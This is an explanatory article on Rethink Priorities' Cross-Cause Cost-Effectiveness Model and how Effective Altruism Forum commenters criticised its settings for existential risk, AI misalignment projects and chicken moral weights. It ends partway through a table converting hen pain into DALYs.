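# How Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model was received and criticised

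## What the model calculates and what its default settings say

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM) is a web tool that estimates, in a single unit, how much good a donation does in three fields: global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk (the chance that humanity loses its long-term potential through extinction or another permanent disaster). Rethink Priorities, a research group that works with foundations and charities, released it in the autumn of 2023. Its first users came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where money and effort help others most, and whose members disagree about which of the three fields that is. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, praised the attempt to compare the fields. But they argued into 2024 over the model's settings for existential risk, its very high figure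 for chicken campaigns, and whether such a tool makes estimates look more precise than they are.

### The research behind the tool

The CCM came near the end of *The CURVE Sequence*, a series of Rethink Priorities reports whose full title is "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation". The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives therefore has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain. Rethink Priorities opened the series with two beliefs that many effective altruists hold, that donors should choose whatever has the highest expected value and that following this rule means prioritising existential risk over everything else.

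The team behind the series doubted both. One report, which counted only the next few generations, found work on existential risk competitive with animal causes and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. Another concluded that the value of such work is astronomical only under a few assumptions about the future. Others examined how donors should give if they dislike risk, for instance because they worry about spending money to no effect. The CCM let readers run calculations of this kind with their own assumptions.

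Rethink Priorities' acknowledgements list eight people who designed and wrote the model: Chase Carter, Derek Shiller, Laura Duffy, Michael Dickens, Peter Wildeford, Marcus Davis, Agustín Covarrubias and Bernardo Baron. Shiller wrote the overview published with the release and answered most of the criticism in the forum thread below it. Dickens said there that he had worked on the model as a contractor, and Shiller credited Duffy with the part on shrimp slaughter. The group did not otherwise say who did what, so Carter's contribution is recorded only in the joint credit.

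### How a result arises

A user starts from a template, such as one for a cage-free campaign (pressure on companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens), and can change its parameters. For an uncertain parameter, the user enters a range instead of a single number by choosing a type of distribution, a confidence interval and outer bounds. The tool draws 150,000 values from each distribution and computes 150,000 results, one from each set of draws. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation. People mostly quote the mean of the results, in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000. Averting one DALY is worth one year of human life in full health.

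The CCM decides at random, in each sample, whether a project succeeds or fails. If a project would avert 10 DALYs per $1,000 if it worked and has a 30% chance of failing, about 70% of the samples show 10 and the rest show zero. A simple model would instead put 7 in every sample. The mean is 7 either way, but only the CCM's method shows how often the money achieves nothing, which a risk-averse donor needs to know. Some projects can also make the problem they address worse, and samples in which this happens count as negative.

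The tool reports results for several degrees of risk aversion alongside the plain expected value. Duffy explained in the thread that she had based the "moderate" level on a Twitter poll, which offered a choice between saving ten lives for certain and gambling on saving 1,000. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would gamble only if the chance of success exceeded 5%, five times the break-even point, so she used 5% as her cut-off. The poll is a thin basis for the setting, and Duffy called the calibration rough and partly a matter of her own intuition.

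One commenter, OscarD, wondered why the tool needed random sampling. If cost-effectiveness is a product of a few uncertain quantities, its distribution can be calculated exactly, or nearly so. Shiller answered that sampling doesn't limit the kind of model one can build, whereas an exact method "will work until it doesn't". Dickens had the same idea as OscarD during development, but the team lacked the capacity to build the alternative. He wrote a version of it in his spare time after the launch.

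What happens inside each sample depends on the field, because Rethink Priorities built a separate sub-model for each.

For global health, the tool does hardly any modelling. It takes published estimates, mostly from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and puts a distribution around each to represent the uncertainty that the published figure leaves out. In the thread, Vasco Grilo noticed that the CCM used a figure of 2 DALYs per $1,000 for direct cash transfers, although Rethink Priorities had elsewhere derived 1.20 from GiveWell's numbers. Shiller replied that the health figures were probably accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

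The animal sub-model does more of the work itself. Leaving aside the chance of failure, the calculation comes to this:

DALYs per $1,000 = animals affected per $1,000 × suffering averted per animal × moral weight

The model calculates the number of animals from the size of the farmed population, the proportion that the project reaches and the project's cost. The moral weight converts a benefit to an animal into an equivalent benefit to a human. It combines the probability that the species is sentient with its welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst experiences the animal can have, expressed as a fraction of the same difference in humans. The default weights come from the Moral Weight Project, earlier research by Rethink Priorities, and users can replace them.

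For existential risk, the sub-model compares the future with and without the project. The project may lower the yearly risk of a catastrophe, or accidentally raise it, but only for a few decades. In most samples the project changes nothing, either because no catastrophe would have happened or because one happens anyway. In a few, humanity survives when it would otherwise have died out, and the sample counts all the years of human life that follow, up to a default cutoff a thousand years from now. The sub-model also counts disasters that kill many people without causing extinction.

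A rough example, using round numbers that are not the tool's own, shows the scale. A population of ten billion over a thousand years adds up to 10 trillion life-years. A project that cuts the chance of losing them by one in a million is worth 10 million life-years in expectation. If it costs $10 million, that is 1,000 life-years per $1,000, many times what the best health charities achieve. If the user sets a later cutoff, the calculation also includes space settlement. In the model, humanity then spreads in all directions at a constant speed, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The population depends on how many habitable star systems that volume contains and how many people live in each.

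A second module evaluates research projects in global health and animal welfare. In this module, research is worthwhile only if it finds an improvement, funders adopt that improvement, and enough money then moves from a weaker project to a stronger one. The module compares the resulting benefit with the good that the research budget would have done if spent directly. Rethink Priorities built this part to help choose among its own possible projects, so the tool had at least one institutional user from the beginning.

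### The default results

Grilo listed the results the model produced with its default settings in a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement. The table shows six of them and the ratio of each to the GiveWell bar, which is the cost-effectiveness GiveWell requires of what it funds.

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Multiple of the GiveWell bar |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell bar | 21 | 1 |
| Shrimp ammonia project | 397 | 19 |
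| Cage-free chicken campaign | 714 | 34 |
| Small natural disaster prevention project | 1,558 | 74 |
| Small AI misalignment project | 1,718 | 82 |
| Small AI misuse project | 269,000 | about 12,800 |

Taken at face value, the list ranks existential risk first, animals second and global health last, but the scores for animal and health projects overlap. Grilo's full list also had a "good" global health project at 39, about level with a project for farmed carp at 37 and close to one for black soldier flies at 46, while a project to make shrimp slaughter less painful scored only 10. The default settings therefore favoured projects for chickens, and for shrimp living in water with too much ammonia, over the best health charities, but they did not favour all animal projects. Duffy attributed the difference to how long the animals suffer, since slaughter is over quickly, whereas a cage or bad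 water harms an animal for much of its life. She added that the team was only somewhat confident of its numbers for hens and shrimp and quite unsure of the rest.

The existential risk figures need even more caution, because they change from run to run. Grilo offered his only as the right order of magnitude. Dan Keys, another commenter, suggested that this is because the model draws too few samples for such rare events. If a project has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, 150,000 samples might include anywhere from zero to three cases in which it does. By that arithmetic, more than a fifth of runs would include none, and the mean depends on a handful of draws. The gap between 1,558 and 1,718 in the table is therefore not meaningful. The two small AI projects, however, differ by a factor of more than 150. If Grilo had the orders of magnitude right, that difference comes from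 the settings chosen for the two templates rather than from chance.

### What the authors meant it for

Rethink Priorities asked users to weigh the results as evidence, alongside other evidence and the tool's limitations. In its overview, it called the CCM "an inadequate tool for definitive comparisons" and wrote that "the CCM can influence what we believe even if it shouldn't decide it." The main goal was to show how the choice of parameters leads to uncertainty about results, and Rethink Priorities recommended experimenting with the settings over simply reading the results. It also listed what the tool could not assess, including campaigns for vegetarianism and efforts to improve how institutions make decisions.

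The publicity was a little less reserved. Norman and Thunberg invited forum readers to an online walkthrough on 28 November 2023 and tied it to Giving Tuesday, the annual day of charitable donations. They asked what readers' views implied about the relative cost-effectiveness of causes and suggested that the CCM might help them answer. Shiller and Bob Fischer, a colleague on the team, were to lead the session, which included a workshop on using the tool. The invitation was consistent with the overview, but people who are shown a calculator just before they donate will probably look at the numbers it produces.

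Rethink Priorities drew lessons more about how the calculation behaves than about how charities rank. It found that the long-run value of reducing existential risk depends above all on two unknown quantities: how long it will be until humanity's successors die out, and how fast they will spread through space. Giving fast expansion almost any probability, however small, makes the expected value of existential risk work enormous.

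When the model was set to include a long future, 150,000 samples were also far too few to give a stable average. The average swung between positive and negative from one run to the next and settled only after billions of samples. Shiller explained in the thread that small differences in the rate of expansion grow into huge differences in population, so the single most extreme sample can determine whether the average is positive or negative. If the project backfired in that sample, the project looks harmful.

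The authors were more surprised that rare combinations of extreme values mattered for ordinary projects too. Some results were too rare and too large to fit on the tool's charts but made up a large share of the expected value. The authors also worried that some parameters might be correlated, since the tool samples them independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads fast, the expected value of existential risk work might be massively negative. They had no particular reason to believe in this correlation but could not rule it out.

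The overview also reported that the best animal projects had a much higher expected value than the best health projects, and listed this among the results that had either confirmed the team's expectations or surprised them. Grilo objected that this could hardly have been a surprise. Shiller agreed, given the moral weights the group had already published, and said he had done a poor job of separating the confirmations from the surprises. When OscarD asked about predictions, Shiller said the team had not recorded any. The claim that the team learned something from the tool therefore rests on their recollection, though anyone can check the swings in sign and the influence of extreme values by running the calculation.

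### First reactions

Most of the early comments were admiring. "Hats off to the RP team," one reader wrote; another found the tool "fantastic", and a third thought Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, would be proud. A commenter who curated the post, giving it a prominent place on the forum, liked its ambition and presentation. Another argued that a community that calls itself neutral between causes has to attempt such comparisons eventually, and that too few people did. Grilo had objections but expected to use the model in his own work on priorities. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* (JKM, 2023) called the series as a whole "thought-provoking" and went on to discuss its gaps.

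Commenters praised Rethink Priorities for attempting the model and for being open about it, but few said they believed the numbers. Caleb, who posts as calebp, came closest to endorsing the content. He was surprised that nobody had published a unified model like this before, thought it could be useful to new funders with no fixed commitments, and found the comparisons within a single field reasonable after a quick look. He also credited Rethink Priorities for publishing its model, since he disliked sharing his own partial models because they took so much context to interpret. His comment then gave a longer list of complaints, several of them about existential risk.

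## The dispute over the existential risk settings

By default, the CCM stops counting the benefits of existential risk work in the year 3023, a thousand years after its release. Michael St. Jules, commenting on Rethink Priorities' overview, thought this horizon suited neither of the main arguments for such work. It was extremely short for longtermists, who hold that the most important effects of present choices lie in the distant future, and several times too long for what he called the "common-sense" case, which rests on the interests of people alive now and perhaps the next few generations. Agustín Covarrubias, one of the model's builders, replied that the team had disagreed and settled on a compromise, though he thought it could also have picked either perspective and kept to it.

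The dispute was about how much of the future to count, and a number in the middle represents neither view. A compromise makes more sense when people disagree about a quantity and the truth probably lies between their estimates. The common-sense case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on counting a thousand years of the future anyway. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) discusses a calculation by Jones that starts from the value of a statistical life, a figure based on what people will pay to lower their own risk of death. Jones concluded that society should spend a substantial fraction of GDP on reducing existential risk from AI, and Chevalier called the core of the argument seemingly "incontrovertible".

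For longtermists, the cutoff matters because of how fast the total grows once people leave the solar system. As an illustration, suppose every region that settlers reach holds the same number of people per unit of volume. Population then grows with the cube of time, as the settled volume does, and the life-years lived up to time T come to

∫₀ᵀ k t³ dt = k T⁴ / 4

where k is a constant. A horizon ten times as long therefore gives 10,000 times the value, whereas a constant population on Earth would give only ten times as much. The CCM's default keeps humanity on Earth until 3023, so the count ends before any of this growth begins.

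Rethink Priorities (2026) built a later model, for a pooled donation fund, that has no single cutoff. Each worldview in the model has a weight between 0 and 1 for each of six periods, the last of which covers everything beyond 500 years. Some worldviews have a cutoff at roughly a hundred years, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*. The model can therefore use a different time horizon for each of the two audiences St. Jules had in mind.

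### The 10²⁰ argument

Zach Stein-Perlman made the most extreme version of the longtermist complaint. He said he had not engaged with the model but expected its defaults to miss nearly all the value at stake. He was thinking of self-replicating spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light, civilisations that take stars apart, and "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. He thought more than 10²⁰ times as much value would come from other sources as from biological humans, and that surviving the present dangers would be worth 10⁷⁰ happy human lives. Since Rethink Priorities planned to use the tool to assess its own research projects, he feared it would undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

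Shiller agreed that the model underestimates the expected value of the far future but thought it more flexible than Stein-Perlman supposed. Users who extend the horizon can set the speed of expansion, the density of stars and the population per star, up to a quintillion minds. They cannot change the welfare of future beings, which the model assumes is the same as that of people today. They also cannot directly specify that digital minds run faster than human ones, though they can imitate this by raising the population per star. The shape of growth is either flat or cubic, and users cannot change it. The calculation also fails for the very distant future because it ignores the end of the universe.

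These settings were hard to use. Caleb found it difficult to enter very large populations per star, and Shiller told him that using this setting for digital people had been a last-minute choice. OscarD modelled a small project against biological risks, with expansion at 90% of light speed, a future of 100 million years and a very low risk of extinction in the last era, but never got more than about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. Shiller explained that extinction is so unlikely in that template that OscarD was probably seeing only samples with smaller catastrophes. When Shiller raised the probability of extinction, the results became very large. Someone with Stein-Perlman's views could therefore enter all of them and still get an unremarkable result.

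The model's module for research projects covers only global health and animal welfare, which limits the worry about Rethink Priorities' own decisions. Stein-Perlman also withdrew part of his criticism, agreeing that long-term work is not 10²⁰ times better than near-term work, mostly because near-term work has long-term effects too. He instead claimed that the model undervalues long-term work by that factor relative to the effects of near-term work that the model counts.

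Shiller doubted that the exact size of the future mattered much for the tool's purpose. For anyone who expects a huge population, the model gives extremely high returns to preventing extinction. Whether to act on that result depends on how that person feels about a tiny chance of success, and a larger population doesn't change that chance. In a footnote, he guessed that the expected value of surviving into the far future was infinite, if it was defined at all. If he is right, no default for the population could be correct.

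### Whether the danger passes

Grilo calculated how low existential risk would have to be for the future to contain 10⁷⁰ lives. If ten billion people live for about a century each, every century adds 10¹⁰ lives. With a constant risk r of existential catastrophe per century, humanity lasts about 1/r centuries on average, so 10⁷⁰ lives require a risk of 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. For comparison, he cited a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%.

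The figure of 10⁻⁶⁰ depends on a constant population. If population grows with the cube of time, the expected total grows with 1/r⁴, where r is the risk, so a risk only 10¹⁵ times lower is enough to multiply the total by 10⁶⁰. Stein-Perlman expected a far larger population, but Grilo had anticipated this reply and pointed out that a civilisation needs a very long time without a catastrophe to become that large.

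Stein-Perlman thought it likely that the risk would fall to practically zero after the "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends once technology matures and society stabilises. He argued that even a low probability of this leaves an expected value close to 10⁷⁰. Grilo replied that people notice how large such a value is more readily than how unlikely it is. He gave the example of a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of rare large values. In such a distribution, a future of 10⁷⁰ lives can have a probability density 10⁴⁰ times lower than a future of 10⁵⁰ lives.

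Grilo's example supports his warning about intuition, but it doesn't show that huge futures are irrelevant. In the distribution he chose, the chance of reaching a given value falls tenfold whenever the value rises tenfold, so every order of magnitude adds the same amount to the expected value. The largest futures would add a negligible amount if the tail were slightly thinner, and would account for most of the expected value if it were slightly thicker. Grilo conceded that any choice of distribution is somewhat arbitrary and urged caution about priorities that depend on that choice.

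The philosopher David Thorstad had already examined how much depends on later risk, in work that the forum post *Summary* describes. In a simple version, every century has the same value v and the same risk r. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r/2, so it is worth

(r/2) × (v/r) = v/2

or half a century of value, however high or low the risk is. Thorstad tried longer-lasting effects on risk, a higher risk, and centuries that become more valuable over time. None of these changes alone made risk reduction by far the best use of resources.

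A sharp fall in risk does change the answer. If the risk were 10% this century and 0.01% in every later one, for example, surviving this century would be worth 10,000 centuries, and halving this century's risk would be worth 5% of that, or 500 centuries. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán explored such patterns for Rethink Priorities by adding changing risks and growing value to a model that Thorstad had helped develop. CCM users can enter such patterns too, by setting a separate yearly risk of extinction for each of several eras. But with the default cutoff, a safe future can add at most a thousand years.

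Pablo, another commenter, argued that the time of perils would probably last a few centuries at most, so most of the total risk would lie in the near future, where people can reduce it comparatively easily. Ryan Greenblatt also thought a time of perils quite likely, because AI might compress much technological change into a short time. Grilo replied to Pablo that rapid change makes the results of any action harder to predict, which may roughly cancel the advantage of being close in time to the danger.

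By this point Grilo accepted that the expected value of the future was astronomical. But he doubted that anyone could make the best futures significantly more likely, because the measurable effects of charitable projects seem to fade within years or decades. He had been donating to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, but he rejected the idea that it was ten orders of magnitude better than an animal welfare fund. The CCM cannot settle this disagreement, because users must either enter a project's effect on risk themselves or accept the default.

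### The AI Misalignment Megaproject

Nuño Sempere thought those defaults were too pessimistic. One template, the AI Misalignment Megaproject, describes an effort to prevent a disaster caused by AI systems that pursue unintended goals. He read it as costing $8 billion to $20 billion, having a 3% chance of success and, after several other discounts, cutting existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%. "Seems like you could do better with $8B," he wrote. He had the same objection to the small misalignment project, which reduces absolute risk by between 0.000001 and 0.000055 if it works.

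Mo Putera pointed out that the defaults were even more pessimistic. The Megaproject has a 2.7% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 70% chance of being good, so the chance of a good effect is 1.9%. Sempere had also left out the 0.8% chance that the project backfires.

These corrections greatly reduce the project's expected effect. Sempere's two figures imply that a success removes about 20% of the risk, since 3% of 20% is 0.6%. With a 1.9% chance of success, the expected cut falls to about 0.4%, and if backfires do as much damage as successes do good, it falls to about 0.2%. The project still looks very good value. If the 0.2% is read as percentage points and applied to a thousand-year total of 10 trillion life-years, it comes to 20 billion life-years, or between 1,000 and 2,500 per $1,000. Grilo's list of default results gives the Megaproject 1,611, about 77 times the GiveWell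 bar. The defaults Sempere objected to therefore already put AI safety far ahead of the best health charities.

Shiller defended the low chance of success because he doubted that money alone could do much. If the technical problem of alignment is very hard, no amount may solve it in time, and if it is easy, someone will probably solve it without the extra billions. If the difficulty is somewhere in between, the political problem of getting companies and governments to adopt the solution remains. He also noted that the template doesn't specify who is spending the money, although a government or an AI industry insider might achieve more than a billionaire with no connection to the field.

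He conceded that the project should perhaps have a somewhat higher chance of having an effect, but a lower chance that the effect is good. This might hardly change the expected value. For example, if the chance of an effect were 10% and the chance that it is good were 55%, the chance of success would exceed the chance of backfiring by one percentage point, almost exactly as before. But the chance of doing harm would rise from 0.8% to 4.5%, which matters a great deal to a risk-averse donor.

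St. Jules noticed that the Megaproject was more likely to fail than the small misalignment project, which this defence doesn't explain. If money has little effect on the problem, a small budget should have even less. He would have expected a larger project to be less likely to do nothing, and more likely both to succeed and to backfire. Covarrubias agreed and said that the team would probably update some of the templates.

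### Natural disasters beside AI alignment

More broadly, Grilo thought he should put very little trust in the default settings for existential risk, because the small natural disaster project scored about as well under them as the two misalignment projects. Yet 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, ranked technical research on AI safety as its top career path, and one could argue that the risk of extinction from natural disasters is astronomically low.

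Shiller agreed with the point about trust. The team had first meant the defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but it could not reach a consensus and chose to distance itself from the defaults instead. But he did not think the result was obviously wrong. Over a thousand years, much of the value of preventing natural disasters comes from preventing relatively small ones, which kill many people without threatening the species. He supposed that 80,000 Hours ranked AI higher because the organisation also considers effects after that period.

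This explanation is reasonable, and it depends on the cutoff. Preventing a disaster that humanity would have survived saves about the same number of lives whether the count stops in 3023 or a million years later, whereas preventing extinction becomes more valuable as the horizon grows. A longer horizon should therefore move the projects' scores further apart, provided that the AI project does more good than harm on average. The defaults also lower the scores of AI projects by giving them a substantial chance of making matters worse. Not all AI work ranked so low under the defaults, however, and the small AI misuse project scored far higher.

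Grilo's comparison shows how much the ranking depends on the time horizon, but it doesn't show a mistake in the calculation. The lack of agreed evidence behind the defaults is a more serious reason for distrust, and Rethink Priorities still reports this problem in its newer model. How to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, biological threats and nuclear war remains uncertain, and small changes in the shares can shift significant portions of the recommended budget.

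### Long-run effects on one side only

Extending the time horizon raises the value of existential risk work but does not change the value of any health or animal project. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' overview explained that this is because the model counts the benefits of preventing a catastrophe for up to a thousand years, but takes a range of published results as given for health projects. It leaves out, for instance, the growth that cash transfers may cause. The commenter cited an estimate that each dollar given to poor households adds $2.50 to the local economy, and asked what a donation would achieve over 20 to 50 years.

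Shiller replied that the team had counted the kind of value people traditionally ascribe to each field. Health projects also affect animals, and animal campaigns may lead people to care about more kinds of beings. But including such side effects would add a lot of uncertainty, and the choice of which to include might determine the result. For animal campaigns, users can already adjust how long a reform lasts and how many animals it reaches.

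Grilo thought the omission made comparing long-term with near-term projects "not that useful". Anyone who cares mainly about the far future would need to know how health and animal projects affect it, and the model does not include those effects. Caleb was willing to treat them as small changes in economic growth, negligible in most cases, unless someone could give a reason to expect larger ones.

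Grilo then quoted a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman about saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when only about seven million people were alive. Twenty more years of one person's life might have brought forward all later economic progress by 1/500,000 of a year. For the seven billion people alive when Shulman wrote, that faster progress would be worth 14,000 life-years, 700 times the 20 years the child gained.

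Greenblatt was not persuaded that one can infer much about the future from this. He argued that most of the remaining risk comes from human activity, and that reaching the same dangers slightly sooner doesn't make them smaller. Delay also loses only about one part in ten billion of the future's value per year. Grilo agreed that Shulman had not meant to rank saving lives today among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

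If Greenblatt is right, the CCM leaves out little of importance on the near-term side. But even a small effect on extinction risk would be an important omission, because the model multiplies such effects by the value of the whole future. Grilo suggested that economic growth might have such an effect, and said he didn't know whether GiveWell's top charities raise or lower the risk.

### Extinction and existential risk

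Caleb suspected that the model confused existential risk with extinction risk, and another commenter found places where its wording switches between the two. The tool describes a successful project as one that reduces "absolute existential risk", but in the settings for future eras, users enter a yearly probability of extinction. An existential catastrophe and extinction can each happen without the other. Humans might die out after handing over to benevolent AI, which need not be a catastrophe, or they might survive under a totalitarian regime that powerful AI makes permanent.

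Shiller replied to Caleb that the model separates extinction from smaller catastrophes but includes no other outcome as bad as extinction. It also leaves out projects that would improve the long-term future without affecting survival. He thought these could be hugely significant but difficult to model with any confidence. "Existential risk" in the tool therefore effectively means "extinction risk".

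The CCM can count an AI takeover that kills everyone, but not one that leaves people alive without power. How much this leaves out depends on how likely such outcomes are. Greenblatt put existential risk from all causes at perhaps 30%, but gave only about 0.1% to a future in which nobody is left to use the resources of space. Nearly all of his concern was about who would control those resources, such as a hostile AI or an autocrat. Grilo thought lasting control of this kind far less likely, and put the probability of a dictatorship holding most of civilisation's resources for more than ten billion years at about one in a million, against Greenblatt's 5%.

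Grilo and Greenblatt also disagreed about how likely human extinction was to be an existential catastrophe. Grilo guessed that only 1% of extinctions would be, because in most cases AI or other descendants of humanity would carry on. Greenblatt first said 10%. He gave a 20% chance that intelligent life would not evolve again on Earth, then halved it because aliens might use the resources instead. He later thought re-evolution was more likely because primates had led to civilisation so quickly. On Grilo's estimate, a model that treats every extinction as the end of all value overstates the long-run loss about a hundredfold.

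Longtermists still disagree about which risks deserve priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that events short of an existential catastrophe can have effects on astronomical timescales, and that altruists should also try to influence the values, institutions and distribution of power that this century might make permanent. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* defends the older focus on extinction. It argues that hardly anything people do now will predictably affect the world trillions of years from now, and that preventing extinction is the clear exception. If that is right, a model limited to extinction leaves out little that donors could hope to change.

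## The chicken campaign figure and the 2024 debate on animal welfare

At the launch, readers argued mostly about existential risk. They examined the chicken figure most closely a year later, in October 2024, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether it would be better to spend an extra $100 million on animal welfare than on global health. The 564 people who voted placed themselves on a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), and their mean position was 0.70.

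The voters chose to take part, so the result reflects opinion among active forum users rather than effective altruists in general. The scale also did not measure how much better voters thought animal welfare was. Published estimates of its advantage differed by a factor of more than 40, although they shared most of their sources. The CCM's estimate was the lowest of those that people compared that week.

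### What Rethink Priorities told the debate

For the debate week, Rethink Priorities wrote a post about what its tools implied. The post repeated the finding from the CCM's launch that the best animal projects far outscored the best health projects, though with somewhat more uncertainty. For readers who thought its moral weights too high, the team cut the upper bound of the chicken welfare range to a tenth of the default and found that the cage-free campaign still looked quite cost-effective.

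The change lowers the average welfare range about tenfold, so the default result of 714 DALYs per $1,000 falls to about 70, still more than three times the GiveWell bar. According to the post, animal projects would also be competitive with moral weights up to 100 times lower. With weights 100 times lower, the campaign would achieve about 7 DALYs per $1,000, a third of the bar. That is competitive only in the loose sense Laura Duffy used in an earlier report, where two causes compete if they are within a factor of ten of each other.

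Rethink Priorities nevertheless thought it "too hasty" to conclude from these results that the $100 million should go to animals. It had not heavily vetted all the default parameters, and many were controversial. It also advised donors who worry about failure or backfire to consult the risk-averse results. In one user's run of a generic chicken project, 19% of samples showed no effect, close to the model's 20% chance that chickens are not sentient. Even so, the most pessimistic risk-averse weighting gave 221 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 16 for the GiveWell bar, so risk aversion alone does little to reverse the ranking.

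The amount of money matters more. The CCM evaluates single projects, and a campaign that spends its first million dollars well may have no good use for its hundredth million. When the team assumed returns in global health diminish more slowly, a companion tool, the Portfolio Builder, gave nearly all of the $100 million to that cause.

### How much a chicken's suffering counts

By default, the CCM puts a chicken's welfare range between 0.002 and 0.87 of a human's. The forum user titotal lowered the bottom of this range by four orders of magnitude, and the result went from 708 to 709. Derek Shiller explained that the tool treats the range as a normal distribution, whose average lies halfway between the bounds. Titotal's change therefore lowers the average only from 0.436 to 0.435.

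Shiller pointed out that with a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical in orders of magnitude, lowering the bottom of the range would raise the average, because the extra uncertainty also stretches the upper tail. If the bounds mark a 90% interval, the average is about 0.23 with the default bounds and about 20 with titotal's, which would mean that a chicken can suffer about twenty times as intensely as a human.

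When titotal objected that hardly anyone believes a chicken's suffering can outweigh a human's, Shiller agreed that the team would probably want to cap such a distribution at 1. With that cap, the two averages are about 0.15 and 0.08, and the campaign would avert roughly 240 or 125 DALYs per $1,000. Someone who only admits that chickens might matter very little will therefore still get a high expected value. To get a much lower one, they have to be fairly confident that chickens matter far less than humans.

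titotal thought most people were confident of that. With an average near one half, the model seems to recommend freeing three chickens from cages before freeing one human from a similarly bad cage, and he believed ordinary intuitions about chickens were many orders of magnitude lower. Shiller answered that the number compares capacities for good and bad experience. A fairer test was whether it would be worse to give an hour's headache to one human or to three chickens. People may still favour humans as they favour their own families, or because humans are capable of art and friendship. He said that the team had not chosen the numbers by intuition and would welcome other principled ways of estimating them.

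But donors were using the number to choose between preventing malaria and getting hens out of cages, and titotal asked why it should apply to that choice and not to his example. When he also asked whether the model's health estimates included any of the other reasons for favouring humans, Shiller confirmed that they did not. Shiller's defence therefore supports the welfare range as a measurement but not the ranking, which treats that measurement as a complete moral weight. A user who cares about friendship or loyalty to humans has to enter a lower weight for chickens to account for this.

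Evidence about how ordinary people compare animal and human suffering is mixed. Stijn Bruers reported a Belgian survey in which most meat eaters' answers implied that a bird's suffering counts as much as a human's. Jeff Kaufman replied that the survey had asked how intense each species' worst suffering is, and that people would answer differently if asked how many birds they would help before one human. Bruers agreed that the wording makes a huge difference. In his experience, someone might value saving one human as much as saving a million birds, yet equate harming one human with harming only a few birds.

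Nick Laing, who runs a human welfare organisation, criticised the research behind the weights. The Moral Weight Project had searched the scientific literature for about 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal feels, such as anxiety-like behaviour, and based its estimates largely on how many of them each species shows. Laing identified four decisions that favoured animals:

- The team included no sceptics of high animal moral weights.
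- It assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare.
- It gave little weight to the number of neurons.
- It counted a behaviour fully even if the feeling behind it might be weaker than in humans.

He estimated that deciding differently could have made the weights between 5 and 500 times lower, though he did not argue that any of the four decisions was wrong.

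Bob Fischer, who led the replies for the project, said the question that mattered was whether the estimates were wrong. He thought nothing in the critique overturned the main finding, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain. Even a 20% credence that animals have no welfare range at all would cut the estimates by only 20%, far less than tenfold. Laing had also acknowledged that some choices went against animals, such as treating a trait as absent when there was no evidence either way. His multipliers were partly guesses, so the range of 5 to 500 is better read as showing how much depends on judgement than as a correction to apply to the CCM.

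### Rebuilding the estimate

Estimates that used the same moral weights still disagreed, so the weights could not explain the difference. *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare* (Simnegar, 2024) followed up an earlier post in which Ariel Simnegar had quoted a multiple of 1,000 in favour of animals from Vasco Grilo's work. In the comments, titotal pointed out that a report by Duffy implied only 60 and the CCM only 35. A donor can reject several assumptions and still prefer animals if the multiple is 1,500, Grilo's latest estimate, but rejecting one or two might change the answer if it is 35. So titotal set out to reproduce the numbers, with help from Shiller.

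The CCM labelled its default for cage-free campaigns as 160 to 3,600 suffering-years averted "per dollar", but the model treated the input as per $1,000. When titotal entered a published range of 12 to 160 chicken-years per dollar in the same field, the estimate for the campaign fell to 23 DALYs per $1,000, about the level of the GiveWell bar. He then set the other parameters to 1 and entered 120 per dollar. The model returned 120 per $1,000 instead of 120,000.

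Shiller confirmed that the label was wrong and promised to correct it. The calculation and the defaults both used amounts per $1,000, so the error did not affect the published results. But anyone who had followed the label and entered their own figure would have underestimated the campaign a thousandfold. The tool had been public for about a year, which suggests that few users had checked this setting against outside data.

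For the number of hens, titotal went back to Rethink Priorities' 2019 report *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, in which Saulius Šimčikas assessed campaigns from 2005 to 2018. Charities had spent about $57 million on cage-free campaigns and won commitments covering 310 million hens at a time. Šimčikas assumed that companies would keep 64% of these commitments and that the effect would last 15 years. After subtracting hens that would have left cages anyway, he estimated about 42 hens per dollar.

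Past success may not continue, because companies had already promised to free nearly 70% of the American flock. A commenter on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health* had earlier judged the marginal dollar "way less impactful" than the average dollar spent before 2018. Duffy's report reduced the estimate by between 20% and 60%, and titotal used the midpoint, which leaves 25.2 hens per dollar. He could not find a source for that reduction and assumed it was a guess.

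### Converting pain into DALYs

The estimated benefit to each hen is based on data from the Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how many hours animals spend in pain of different intensities. Caged hens, for instance, spend 323 hours unable to nest, which the project classes as disabling pain, compared with 16 hours for hens in cage-free barns. Duffy converted these hours into DALYs by comparing the project's descriptions of pain with the Global Burden of Disease study's disability weights for human illnesses. The table applies the midpoints of her ranges to the hours that titotal used.

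| Pain | Hours averted per hen | DALYs per year of this pain | DALYs averted per hen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | 274 | 2 to 10 | 0.19 |
| Hurtful | 2,259 | 0.1 to 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Annoying | 4,645 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.01 |

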